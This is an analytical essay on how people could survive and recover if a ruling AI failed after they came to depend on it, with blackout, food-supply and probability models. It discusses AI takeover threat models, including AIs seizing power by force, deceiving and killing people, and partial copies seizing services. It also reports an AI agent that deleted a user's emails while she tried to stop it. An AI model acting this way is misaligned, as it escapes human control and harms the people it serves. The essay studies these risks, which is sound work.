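Singh and colleagues report that in 2026 AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. This shows how quickly people hand over work when an AI does it well. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI stopped, because the figure could be the same whether the engineers had kept all their skills or could no longer find a bug unaided. Fan points out that records of AI use show tasks and results, but not whether the user could manage alone. In the model above, such records show that *Ψ* is growing, but not whether *h* is shrinking.

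Surveys don't settle this either. In one that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw skills declining, but that is their impression rather than a test of anyone's skills. A company could learn more by switching off its AI for a week and comparing the results with work done before it adopted AI.

Such a test would still measure only part of the dependence that a singleton could create. Google's engineers can read the code they approve, and Waymo's driverless cars call a human specialist when a road is unclear. People still run the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. If every AI model stopped tomorrow, companies would lose a lot of time and money, but nearly all the machines, textbooks and experienced workers from before the AI boom would still be there.

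## What would fail first, and could people recover?

Electricity would probably matter more than anything else the AI ran, because water pumps, phones, hospitals and fuel stations all need it. No blackout has covered the whole world, so the rough order of failure has to be estimated from regional blackouts, models of larger ones, and how long batteries, tanks and warehouse stocks last.

| Time after the stop | What fails | What delays the failure |
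|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | Grid control, phone networks, card payments | Automatic protection, batteries, cash |
| Days | Piped water, fuel deliveries, hospitals | Water tanks, emergency generators |
| Weeks | Food distribution | Food in homes, shops and warehouses |
| A year or more | Fertiliser, spare parts, harvests | Stocks, scrap, hand tools, draft animals |

These times assume roughly today's stocks. If the AI had delivered everything just before people needed it, shops could be empty within days.

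### The first hours

The power might stay on for a while after the AI stopped, because generators and power lines have automatic devices that respond to small disturbances without orders from a control centre. But electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and demand changes all day. If nobody decided which power stations to run, the gap between supply and demand would grow until equipment disconnected automatically to prevent damage.

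That last stage can be very quick, as it was in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single cause. Voltage and power had been oscillating that morning. Operators damped the oscillations, but their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants did not respond automatically to the rise, and some conventional plants did less to control it than the rules required. Generators that had been helping to hold the voltage down then began to disconnect, and each loss pushed it higher.

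ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts the first large loss, in Granada, at 12:32:57. Twenty-four seconds later, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. An automatic defence cut off customers, but it is meant for power shortages, and here the voltage was too high. About 58% of Spain's equipment for lowering the voltage was in use, and staff didn't have enough time to switch on the rest by hand.

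Manual controls would therefore do little to prevent a fast collapse after a ruling AI stopped. They would matter more for the restart.

Phones and payments would fail within hours. Many mobile masts have only a few hours of battery power, and a card payment needs electricity, a network and a working bank computer. If the AI had run the banks, card payments would fail even where the power was still on.

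### Why a grid has to restart in order

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total shutdown, operators have to begin with the few that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric or gas plants with a battery or a small generator. This is called a black start. UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, an entry in the United Nations' list of hazards, uses the term for the whole process of restoring a network.

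The operators connect a little demand to the first plant, then add more plants and more demand in small steps to build a small working grid, called an island. If they connect a whole city at once, the plant slows down and disconnects. Before joining two islands, they have to match the voltage and the timing of the alternating current, or the surge may shut both down.

| Time in Spain, 28–29 April 2025 | Step in the restoration |
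|---|---|
| 12:44 | A first line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 23:00 | Spain meets about 51% of demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is restored |
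| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | Spain meets 99.95% of demand |

The early steps come from an ENTSO-E announcement (2025). Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the number of islands and the time for Portugal. The last two times come from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Recovery took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

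Help from outside sped up the restoration. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Morocco supplied 900 megawatts and France up to 2,000. Gas plants raised their output from about 5,000 megawatts before the blackout to about 12,000. Spain's four running nuclear plants shut down safely but needed emergency generators to power their cooling, and they took no part in the restoration.

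After a worldwide stop, no region could get power from a working neighbour, as Spain did from France after the Iberian blackout. That alone wouldn't prevent a restart, since Spain's hydroelectric plants and Portugal's two black-start plants could start without outside power. But the Iberian operators also had trained staff, written plans and equipment they understood. If the people in each region had none of these, a recovery that took sixteen hours in Iberia could take months, even if every turbine were undamaged.

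### Water, fuel and hospitals

In a long national blackout, the supplies people need to stay alive would be at risk from about the third day, according to Domestic Preparedness, a US publication on emergency planning. It adds that government could not respond effectively, even if every level worked together. Piped water lasts until the tanks drain, unless it flows downhill all the way from its source. Filling stations may still have fuel in their underground tanks, but most of their pumps need electricity. Hospitals and nuclear plants can run generators only as long as someone delivers diesel.

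OSAC, a US government body that gives security advice to organisations abroad, recommends keeping at least two weeks of food at home and warns that water purification may fail in a blackout. A food store like this gives people time to make local arrangements.

*Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) considered water, sanitation, shelter, clothing, health and transport after a global loss of electricity. It concluded that nearly everyone's needs could be met in the short and medium term, and that food would be the biggest challenge. People might not manage this in practice, even though it is possible. Boiling water needs no electricity, but a city of ten million people would still have to find the fuel, and people who have never heard of cholera may not know that they should boil it.

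### How long could people eat without electricity?

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how a long blackout reduces the food that reaches people. The model links the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tracks how a shortage in one affects the others over time. For example, a lack of electricity stops fuel deliveries, which stops lorries, which keeps workers at home. The researchers checked the model against the 2019 Venezuelan blackouts, then applied it to two possible disasters in the United States.

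In one scenario, a cyberattack badly damages the grid, and recovery takes weeks or months. People eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food equally. In the other, a nuclear explosion high above the country creates an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electrical equipment across most of it. Recovery takes a year, and famine could follow.

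A ruling AI that crashed would leave transformers and power lines undamaged, so its failure would be more like the cyberattack, except that people might take longer to get the equipment running. If they needed a year to learn how to operate it, they would be as hungry as if it had burned. The model's assumption of equal sharing would also be hard to meet without working phones and payments, and the model is based on only one real disaster, during which the rest of the world kept its power.

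### What would happen to harvests?

The main study of farming after a worldwide loss of infrastructure is by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator and compared yields with the nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers use in each cell, allowing for climate and soil. The model has the form

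ln(*μ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

where *μ* is the expected yield, each *x* is an input or a local condition, and each *β* measures its effect. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, effects multiply. If losing irrigation left 70% of a harvest and losing fertiliser left 80%, losing both would leave 56%. The model has no interactions, so it can't show that fertiliser may do less good on dry land.

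Moersdorf and colleagues then changed the inputs to fit a world without industry. In the first year, farmers have no powered irrigation and only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, from leftover stocks. They can still run tractors, because the world's diesel stocks would cover more than a year of farming's normal use. From the second year, fertiliser, pesticides and tractors are gone. Cattle pull the ploughs and supply all the manure.

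| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Some highly industrial farming regions, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75%. Africa would lose about 26% on average, because its farmers now use fewer of these inputs.

The true losses would probably be larger than the model estimates. It leaves out seed supply, crop varieties, farmers' knowledge and the health of the animals, mostly for lack of data. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and there may not be enough traditional seed to plant all the present farmland. The model also tends to overestimate yields where they are already very low, as they would be on farms that lost almost everything they depend on. And it compares farms that exist today, where farmers who have always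 ploughed with oxen do it much better than someone new to it would.

An earlier study cited by Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that yields would fall by 60%, to pre-industrial levels. Even that would not starve 60% of the population, because people could eat much of the corn and soy that now feeds animals. World food reserves last about four to seven months. If food production fell 45% short of what people need, a six-month reserve shared by everyone could cover the gap for about thirteen months, long enough for another harvest in most places.

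After forty years of AI rule, the starting point might be much worse. People might live on factory-made food, with the old farmland under forest and hardly any cattle left. The 48% fall in harvests would then not apply, because there would be no harvest to begin with. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed one working animal for every five hectares. At that rate, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million animals, along with harnesses, ploughs and people who could use them.

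### Would most people die within a year?

People often repeat that 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid. The figure seems to come from a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse leads to deaths on that scale, and asked whether that was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission that advised Congress on the danger of such pulses, said the figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could support about 30 million people as a mainly rural economy.

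That is an expert's rough judgement about a number from a novel. Thirty million is close to the population of the United States in 1860, but farmers had not yet ploughed much of the Midwest and the Great Plains, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people the land could feed. In the crop model, North American yields fall by almost 48% once stocks are gone, but the region exports food and feeds a lot of its grain to animals, so lost harvests alone would not kill nine people in ten.

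A very high death toll is still possible, because people can starve while food rots elsewhere, and hunger makes disease and violence worse. Blouin and colleagues' result supports a warning of famine after a year without power, but not a death toll of 90%. That figure would be more believable if all food came from machines that nobody could run.

### What a stopped ruler adds to a blackout

Some of the AI's machines might keep running after it stopped, unlike machines in a blackout. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that robots left without central supervision could develop dangerous behaviour. For example, military drones might start wars, and self-copying machines might spread or evolve. The drones are the more immediate worry, because one with a charged battery and an old list of targets could attack without evolving first.

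Designers would have to decide in advance what each machine does when it loses contact with the AI. If they all stopped, people would lose services that could have outlasted the AI, but if they all continued, some would soon be following orders that no longer made sense. A water pump should carry on and an armed drone should land. A robot that gives a patient insulin should also carry on, but it should adjust the dose as the patient's needs change.

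Medical and brain implants raise the same problem. Today's pacemakers keep the heart beating without a network connection, but an implant that relied on the AI for each decision could fail in a billion people at once, long before anyone ran out of food. Engineers could avoid this by building the essential function into the device, although a brain implant that did much of a person's thinking might be too complex for that.

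The AI's protection would also end. If it had been finding new diseases early, the next outbreak could spread through a hungry population with no working laboratories. If it had been cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, temperatures would climb quickly once it stopped. Researchers call this termination shock, and Moersdorf and colleagues list it among the dangers to the world's food. People might also build a rival AI that the first one had prevented, perhaps in a desperate attempt to restore electricity. Any of these dangers could come after the first week, when recovery was already under way.

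### Extinction, permanent collapse or slow recovery?

Sienicki and Sienicki define civilisational collapse as a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain present global civilisation. It is irreversible only if people can never regain enough capacity for a viable future, even one unlike the present.

| Outcome | Definition | Evidence that it would follow a stop |
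|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living humans remain | A cause of death that reaches every isolated, self-sufficient group |
| Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never regain enough capacity | A lasting obstacle, such as hostile machines or the loss of something they cannot replace |
| Slow recovery | People regain enough capacity, perhaps after centuries | Survivors with food, seed, usable materials and a way to pass on skills |

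Hunger could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Fishing villages, herders and remote farms might survive if they didn't depend on the AI for anything vital. Anyone who argues that the failure would cause extinction has to explain what would kill these groups too. A failed power grid could not, but runaway machines or an engineered disease might kill them.

Irreversible collapse is harder to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Survivors might have trouble restarting industry if earlier generations had used up the coal and oil near the surface. But they would also have enormous amounts of refined metal in idle machines, which no earlier society had. We would need evidence about fuels, soils and skills to judge which mattered more, and the studies of food and electricity cover only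 the first year or two.

Sienicki and Sienicki also write the chance of a permanent disaster that comes through a catastrophe as

*p*(1 − *Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophic stop, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once it has happened. If *p* were 10% and *Q* were 98%, both invented numbers, the chance of a permanent disaster by this route would be 0.2%. Raising *Q* to 99% would halve that risk, just as halving *p* would. This is why work on recovery can be as valuable as work on prevention.

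Their list of permanent outcomes also includes one in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future. People under a ruling AI could already be in that position. If the AI failed, those who survived the hunger might regain a freedom they would not have regained otherwise.

### Restart the AI or rebuild without it?

Restarting part of the AI would be the quickest way to restore services, if it worked. People might bring back only the programs that balance the grid and direct food deliveries. As in a black start of a power grid, they could begin with a small copy of the AI running one region from a data centre beside a hydroelectric plant, and connect other regions later. The plant could power the data centre directly, so the AI could restart before the grid, which may need the AI to run.

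Restarting the AI would be dangerous because whatever made it stop might still be there. If the AI had ruled badly, people would also have to decide whether to give it back power in exchange for food. Even a partial copy could be hard to limit, since its fastest way to restore other services might be to take control of them.

Rebuilding without the AI avoids these risks but takes far longer. People would have to make simple tools, relearn trades and replace machines that nobody understands. Older software might give them a middle way. A simple program that schedules lorries or predicts electricity demand doesn't need superintelligence, and people could check what it does.

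People could try to restart the AI while learning to live without it, but they would have to start rebuilding before they knew whether the restart had worked. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year, while there is still diesel, as the time to build wagons and tools, set up communications and learn new ways of farming. If people spent that year waiting for the AI to come back, and it didn't, they would enter the second year without tractors or ploughs. A failed restart in April might be harmless if farmers had planted without waiting for it.

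If the restart succeeds, people would also lose little by planting anyway. The choice would be harder for things that both planting and the restart need, such as the last diesel or the few engineers who understand the machines. A region with a month of food would have good reason to gamble on the restart, while one with two years of food could wait and examine the fault.

### How could people prepare?

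A safe mode would help most in the first hours, when people are too slow to respond. It could be limited to keeping the grid balanced, keeping water moving, landing the armed drones and telling everyone what had happened. Separate, simple controllers in each region could do most of this without running the AI's software or sharing its bugs.

People would also need controls they could use, such as valves with handles and power stations with a local control room. Instructions should be stored near the equipment they describe, on paper or something else that needs no electricity. The most urgent pages would cover starting the nearest power station, making water safe and growing food in the local soil.

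The Iberian blackout shows why practice matters too. Portugal kept a 990-megawatt gas plant in reserve, outside the electricity market, but its two black-start plants still needed more than one attempt. ENTSO-E's panel made recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication. Under a ruling AI, a region could cut itself off for one day each year and run its own grid. Some people would lose power and a few might die, but the drill may not find the faults if it carries no risk of failure.

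Food supplies would need separate preparation. Moersdorf and colleagues describe several options, including larger stores, simple foods such as nutrients extracted from leaves, and farming that uses fewer industrial inputs. Each has drawbacks. Large stores are expensive and could raise food prices for poor people. Organic farming may need more land, and small farms may cope worse with a local drought. Many of the foods proposed for other disasters, such as protein grown from natural gas, would be of little use here because they depend on industry.

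A ruling AI with an economy a hundred times the size of today's could easily pay for a year's grain for everyone, a bank of traditional seed in each district and a herd of working cattle. People could ask for these things before any AI took power, and most of them would also be useful after an ordinary disaster.

### Should a ruling AI have an expiry date?

Some researchers who study lock-in propose deliberately building AI that expires, gradually gets worse or regularly returns to an earlier state, so that bad rule cannot last forever. Each interruption would give people a chance to change the AI's goals or replace it. The idea is meant for systems of roughly human ability, and an AI that could redesign itself might remove the expiry date.

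If people depended on the AI, its planned expiry would be a late-stage failure, but a date known decades in advance would let them stockpile supplies and train engineers. Gradual decay would be more dangerous, because an AI that got worse at running hospitals would harm patients for years before it lost the ability to rule. It might also become unable to hand over control safely.

Letting the AI's authority expire while keeping its services running would be safer. Its right to make laws could end every twenty years unless people renewed it, while the pumps and power stations continued under simpler software. This would work only if the designers had separated governing from running services from the start. A bad ruler would have a strong incentive to combine the two, because people would then lose their water if they ended its rule.

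## Is such a failure more likely than lasting hostile control?

Late failure and lasting hostile control can both happen in the same history. A hostile AI might keep people alive on rations for three hundred years and then crash, leaving them to starve. This would look like lasting hostile control if judged after a century, but like a late failure if judged after a thousand years.

A fair comparison therefore needs a date. By any given date after a takeover, one of four things will usually have happened:

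- The AI killed everyone early, during the takeover or in the expansion that followed.
- The AI is still running and acts against people's interests.
- The AI is still running and rules well.
- The AI, good or bad, stopped while people depended on it and did not recover in time.

A few cases fit none of these, and the calculations below leave them out. People might overthrow the ruler, or it might stop when hardly anyone needed it. Asking which outcome will happen "eventually" doesn't help, because every ruler must stop when the universe runs out of usable energy.

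### What have people estimated?

Turchin and Denkenberger call late-stage halting "a low-probability event". They expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the moment AI gains global power, and then decline. They give no number and leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work. But they ask for more attention to halting, and warn that the more advanced a ruling AI became, the more dangerous its halt could be.

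Growiec and Prettner come closer to a calculation. They write the chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over. *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and *p*₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first cannot be corrected later. The first half of the formula covers AIs that start with bad goals, and the second half covers AIs that start with good goals and later go wrong. Growiec and Prettner's fifth failure, in which the AI stops working, belongs mostly in the second half.

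They know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known guesses about the overall probability of doom. The table shows what three of these sets imply once an AI has taken over.

| Name of the set | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Bad goals from the start | Good goals at first, but not correctable | Good and correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
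| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |

Late failure would account for only part of the fifth column, which also includes AIs whose goals drift and AIs that let the side effects of growth pile up. Growiec and Prettner don't say how much of the column is late failure. The column is also not an upper limit, because late failure could happen outside it: a hostile ruler could crash, and so could a good and correctable one with a faulty component.

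Nobody seems to have published a separate probability for an AI failing after humanity depends on it, and estimates of doom as a whole can't supply one. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. His figure covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Someone who expected AI to kill people early and someone who expected it to crash late could give the same figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people also use "doom" for different outcomes, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

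### How fast does a yearly risk add up?

Without an estimate, the most useful thing to do is to work out how high the yearly risk of failure would have to be. Growiec and Prettner's formula for *M*(*t*), humanity's chance of surviving to time *t*, works equally well for a ruler:

*M*(*t*) = *e*^(−total of the hazard rates up to *t*)

If the hazard rate is constant at *h* a year, the chance of a failure within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*ht*). Only failures that the AI doesn't recover from in time count towards *h*, so it could have an outage every week and still have a very low hazard rate.

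| Risk per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the yearly risk of failure is a constant *h*, failure is certain eventually, and the average lifespan is 1/*h* years. A ruler with a risk of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average.

The result can be very different if the risk falls over time. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years as the AI learns from its faults. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.29 even if the AI rules forever, so the chance that it ever fails is 1 − *e*^(−0.29), or about 25%, with nearly all of that risk in the first century.

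Failure is still certain eventually unless the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and drops to half of that after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty and so on. The chance of failure is 21% within a century and 68% within a million years, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Growiec and Prettner note that in some such cases the expected lifespan is infinite even though the end is certain.

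*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect the risk of failure to fall over time. A ruling AI that began with enough stability to last a few decades could use that time to make itself more secure, extending its expected life to a few hundred years and then further. This seems plausible for faults that show up in small ways before they become fatal, but less convincing for a bug that gives no warning.

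If the risk does fall over time, failure is most likely in the early years, when people still have their own skills and machines. In the example where the risk halves every twenty years, the chance of a catastrophe drops from 25% to about 13% if dependence rises steadily from nothing to complete over the first forty years, and if the chance that a failure is catastrophic is proportional to dependence at the time.

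### Does a long list of possible faults make failure likely?

Earlier sections described many ways a ruling AI could stop, and hazard rates from separate causes add up. Twenty causes, each with a risk of 0.01% a year, would together create a risk of 0.2% a year, or an 18% chance of failure over a century.

But the length of the list doesn't show how often the failures would happen. Many of the entries are random hardware faults, which spare copies would almost eliminate. Most of the remaining risk would come from bad updates, slow decay and faults that all the copies share. A ruler that changed itself less often could reduce at least the risk from bad updates. Turchin and Denkenberger think the number of ways AI could cause a catastrophe suggests that there are more to come. That's reasonable, but it applies to hostile control as much as to breakdown.

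The lack of rivals makes a breakdown worse, but it would also make a bad ruler harder to remove. A singleton has no outsiders to copy repairs from or to rescue its people. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that global governance becomes a single point of failure for the whole world, which might lead to outcomes such as global suicide or a totalitarian regime too well entrenched to resist.

Hanson's emphasis has since moved towards the second danger. He had long worried that a world government might rot or commit civilisational suicide, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. He was writing about governments run by people, but the point also applies to AI, since a competent AI would be better at both avoiding breakdown and holding on to power.

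One of Hanson's readers argues that if a centre controls its parts too tightly, the system can only fail all at once. If so, hostile rulers might break down more often than benign ones, because they have to closely watch and direct people who want to escape them. A popular ruler could leave most decisions to the regions.

### Did past rulers fall for reasons that would still apply?

No past regime has come close to lasting forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. If regimes lasted a hundred years on average and their risk of failure were constant, that risk would be 1% a year, and a regime would be more likely than not to fail within a century.

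*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this record is weak evidence about an AI. It lists four causes of past instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. A world ruler has no foreign enemies. An AI doesn't age, and loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose defection makes a coup possible. A dominant ruler could probably also stop any new technology from helping its opponents. If 99% of the past risk came from causes that an AI would not face, a risk of 1% a year would fall to 0.01%.

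It is uncertain how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also reports an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a new leader can change a regime's ideas without ending the regime. Sandberg's result is more relevant to how long a ruler lasts, and it suggests that an immortal ruler would gain little time in power unless it had also dealt with coups, revolts and invasions. How long an AI ruled would therefore depend heavily on the loyalty of its own parts.

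Past regimes have another weakness as evidence for late failure. When a dictator fell, another government usually took over, and farmers went on farming. These endings are good evidence that hostile rule tends not to last, but much weaker evidence about whether a ruler would stop working while everyone depended on it. Old software has a similar weakness, because its owners usually retire it once they have a replacement.

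The historical records also differ in how risk changes with age. It rose for ancient states but seems constant for firms. Neither pattern matches the falling risk that *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, but states and firms, unlike an AI, could not be restored from a backup.

### Could a mediocre AI win power and then break down?

An AI would seem to need extraordinary skill to defeat all of humanity, and that skill should also help it find its own bugs. Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) questions whether it would need that much skill. Kendiukhov thinks most takeover stories require a brilliant AI because they assume fairly competent human defenders. If the defenders are bad enough, an AI slightly above human level in the relevant fields might succeed.

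Kendiukhov's evidence comes from mistakes at AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, and the team was asleep until the run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her real email account. It began deleting messages, and her attempts to stop it failed until she ran to her computer. Kendiukhov extends the pattern to cases such as a government ordering a company to switch off its safety filters, companies rejecting safety methods that add 2% to costs, and people openly helping an AI that is visibly working against humanity.

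Kendiukhov's argument makes it easier to believe that such an AI would break down after it took power, though he doesn't argue this himself. An AI that won easily might still be unable to maintain power grids for forty years. People careless enough to lose to a mediocre AI would probably also have left bugs in it.

There are reasons to doubt this extension. A mediocre AI would probably fail early, while people still ran the power stations and could manage without it. One reader of Kendiukhov's post describes a milder outcome like this, in which buggy, hostile software makes the internet almost unusable, chip production mostly stops and AI development stalls, but people survive. A late failure requires an AI that can replace human work everywhere but can't keep itself running. It might not stay at that level for long, since it could use its years in power to improve itself or build a better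 successor.

Carelessness doesn't always make a system stop, either. The OpenAI model kept running with its aim reversed, and the same fault in a ruling AI would mean hostile control.

### Does taking power prove that an AI can keep running?

That depends on how the AI took power. Growiec and Prettner think people might voluntarily hand over decisions to AI under pressure from competition. An AI that gained power this way would have spent years running factories, banks and power grids, and won each job by doing it well. Its record would be evidence of reliability, although people would still have been there to correct its mistakes during that period.

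An AI that seized power by force would have shown that it could plan, deceive and fight. These skills overlap less than they seem to with the skills needed for maintenance. A takeover plan might have to work only once, over a few months, but ruling for centuries requires avoiding every fatal mistake. Still, an AI that could outwit everyone on Earth would probably see the need for backups, and most goals would give it a reason to look after itself.

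So the AI's competence makes late failure less likely, and much less likely from faults it can foresee. Competence helps less against faults caused by new conditions, such as software running at a scale that nobody has tried before.

### Would anyone survive to depend on it?

If the AI kills everyone early, nobody is left for a later breakdown to harm. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have almost no use for people. Human help would slow down work such as designing experiments or building power plants. If the AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could get more variety, for less energy, from many kinds of AI mind. For almost any preference an AI might have, keeping people would not be the best way to satisfy it.

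The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt draws a different conclusion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he accepts that an AI with total power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough to save people.

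Greenblatt guesses that if a misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people die on average, and the chance of literal human extinction within 300 years is about 25%. Roughly 15 percentage points come from industrial growth, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

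Others find these figures too hopeful. One of Greenblatt's readers gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about people even a little, and doubts that training could instil slight but genuine concern in an AI otherwise misaligned enough to take over. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back instead of letting industry kill them.

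Greenblatt's least resource-intensive ways of sparing people would leave them extremely dependent on the AI. It might destroy the natural environment and keep the survivors in a shelter, where it would have to supply all their air, water and food. If it then failed, they would probably die sooner than people under a benevolent ruler, because those people would still have soil and rivers. An AI that cares only slightly about people may also do little to prepare them for its own breakdown.

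AI Impacts calls murdering all humans suicide for an AI that still needs them to run its supply chain, so a hostile AI may wait to kill people until it can replace them. People could come to depend on it while it waits. If it crashed then, that would be a late failure, or close to one, and might save people from a ruler that was about to kill them.

### Which assumptions favour which outcome?

Suppose that there are 1,000 separate takeovers, that half of the AIs are hostile, and that a quarter of those kill everyone early, a share borrowed from Greenblatt's figure for extinction. That leaves 375 hostile rulers with living subjects and 500 benign ones. Suppose also that all 875 have the same constant risk of failure, and that everyone alive depends on them.

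| After 100 years | Risk of 0.01% a year | Risk of 0.1% a year | Risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone killed early | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Hostile rule continues | 371 | 339 | 138 |
| Benign rule continues | 495 | 452 | 184 |
| Late failure | 9 | 83 | 553 |

Late failure is the rarest outcome at the two lower rates and by far the most common at the highest. It becomes more likely than lasting hostile control at a risk of about 0.36% a year. The next table gives this threshold under other assumptions, and the risk at which late failure becomes more likely than lasting hostile control and early killing combined.

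| Share of rulers that are hostile | Share of those that kill everyone early | Risk needed to overtake lasting hostile control | Risk needed to overtake that plus early killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.07% a year | 0.10% a year |
| 50% | 25% | 0.36% a year | 0.51% a year |
| 90% | 25% | 0.63% a year | 0.97% a year |
| 50% | 90% | 0.09% a year | 1.8% a year |

In the last row, lasting hostile control is rare because hostile AIs nearly always kill people at once, leaving few of them with anyone to rule. A late failure of a benign AI could then easily be more likely. But most people who worry about hostile AI would surely count early killing as part of what they fear. If it is counted, the risk of late failure must be much higher for it to be the more likely outcome.

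These thresholds are all for one century. Over a thousand years, a yearly risk one-tenth as large would be enough if it stayed constant. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every twenty years, the total chance of failure would never rise above 25%, however long the AIs ruled. In the first example, late failure would then never become more likely than lasting hostile control, because that would take a total chance of 30%.

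Benign rulers may also turn hostile. If that happens at a constant rate *d* and failure at a constant rate *f*, the share of benign rulers that fail before they turn is

*f*/(*f* + *d*)

With *f* at 0.01% a year and *d* at 0.03%, three in four AIs would turn hostile before they failed. That would make hostile control more likely over time, though an AI that had turned hostile could still fail later. This is another reason the stability of an AI's goals matters as much as that of its machines.

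Early killing is the most likely outcome if most AIs that take over have bad goals and lack even a slight preference for keeping people alive. If they had that preference and were also good at maintaining themselves, the result would be lasting hostile control. Benign rule lasts if people learn to give AI good goals and the risk of breakdown is low or falls quickly. Late failure requires that many people survive the takeover and lose the ability to manage without the AI. It also requires that the AI's yearly risk of breakdown stay at a few tenths of a percent or more for a century, or a few hundredths of a percent or more for a millennium.

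Nobody has measured that risk, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred. But a few tenths of a percent a year is a high rate for an AI that can test its updates, keep spare copies and take as long as it likes. So unless hostile takeovers turn out to be rare, hostile control seems more likely than late failure over a single century, especially if hostile control includes cases where the AI kills people early on. Over thousands of years the two are much closer in likelihood, and the comparison depends mostly on whether the AI can keep lowering its own risk of failure.
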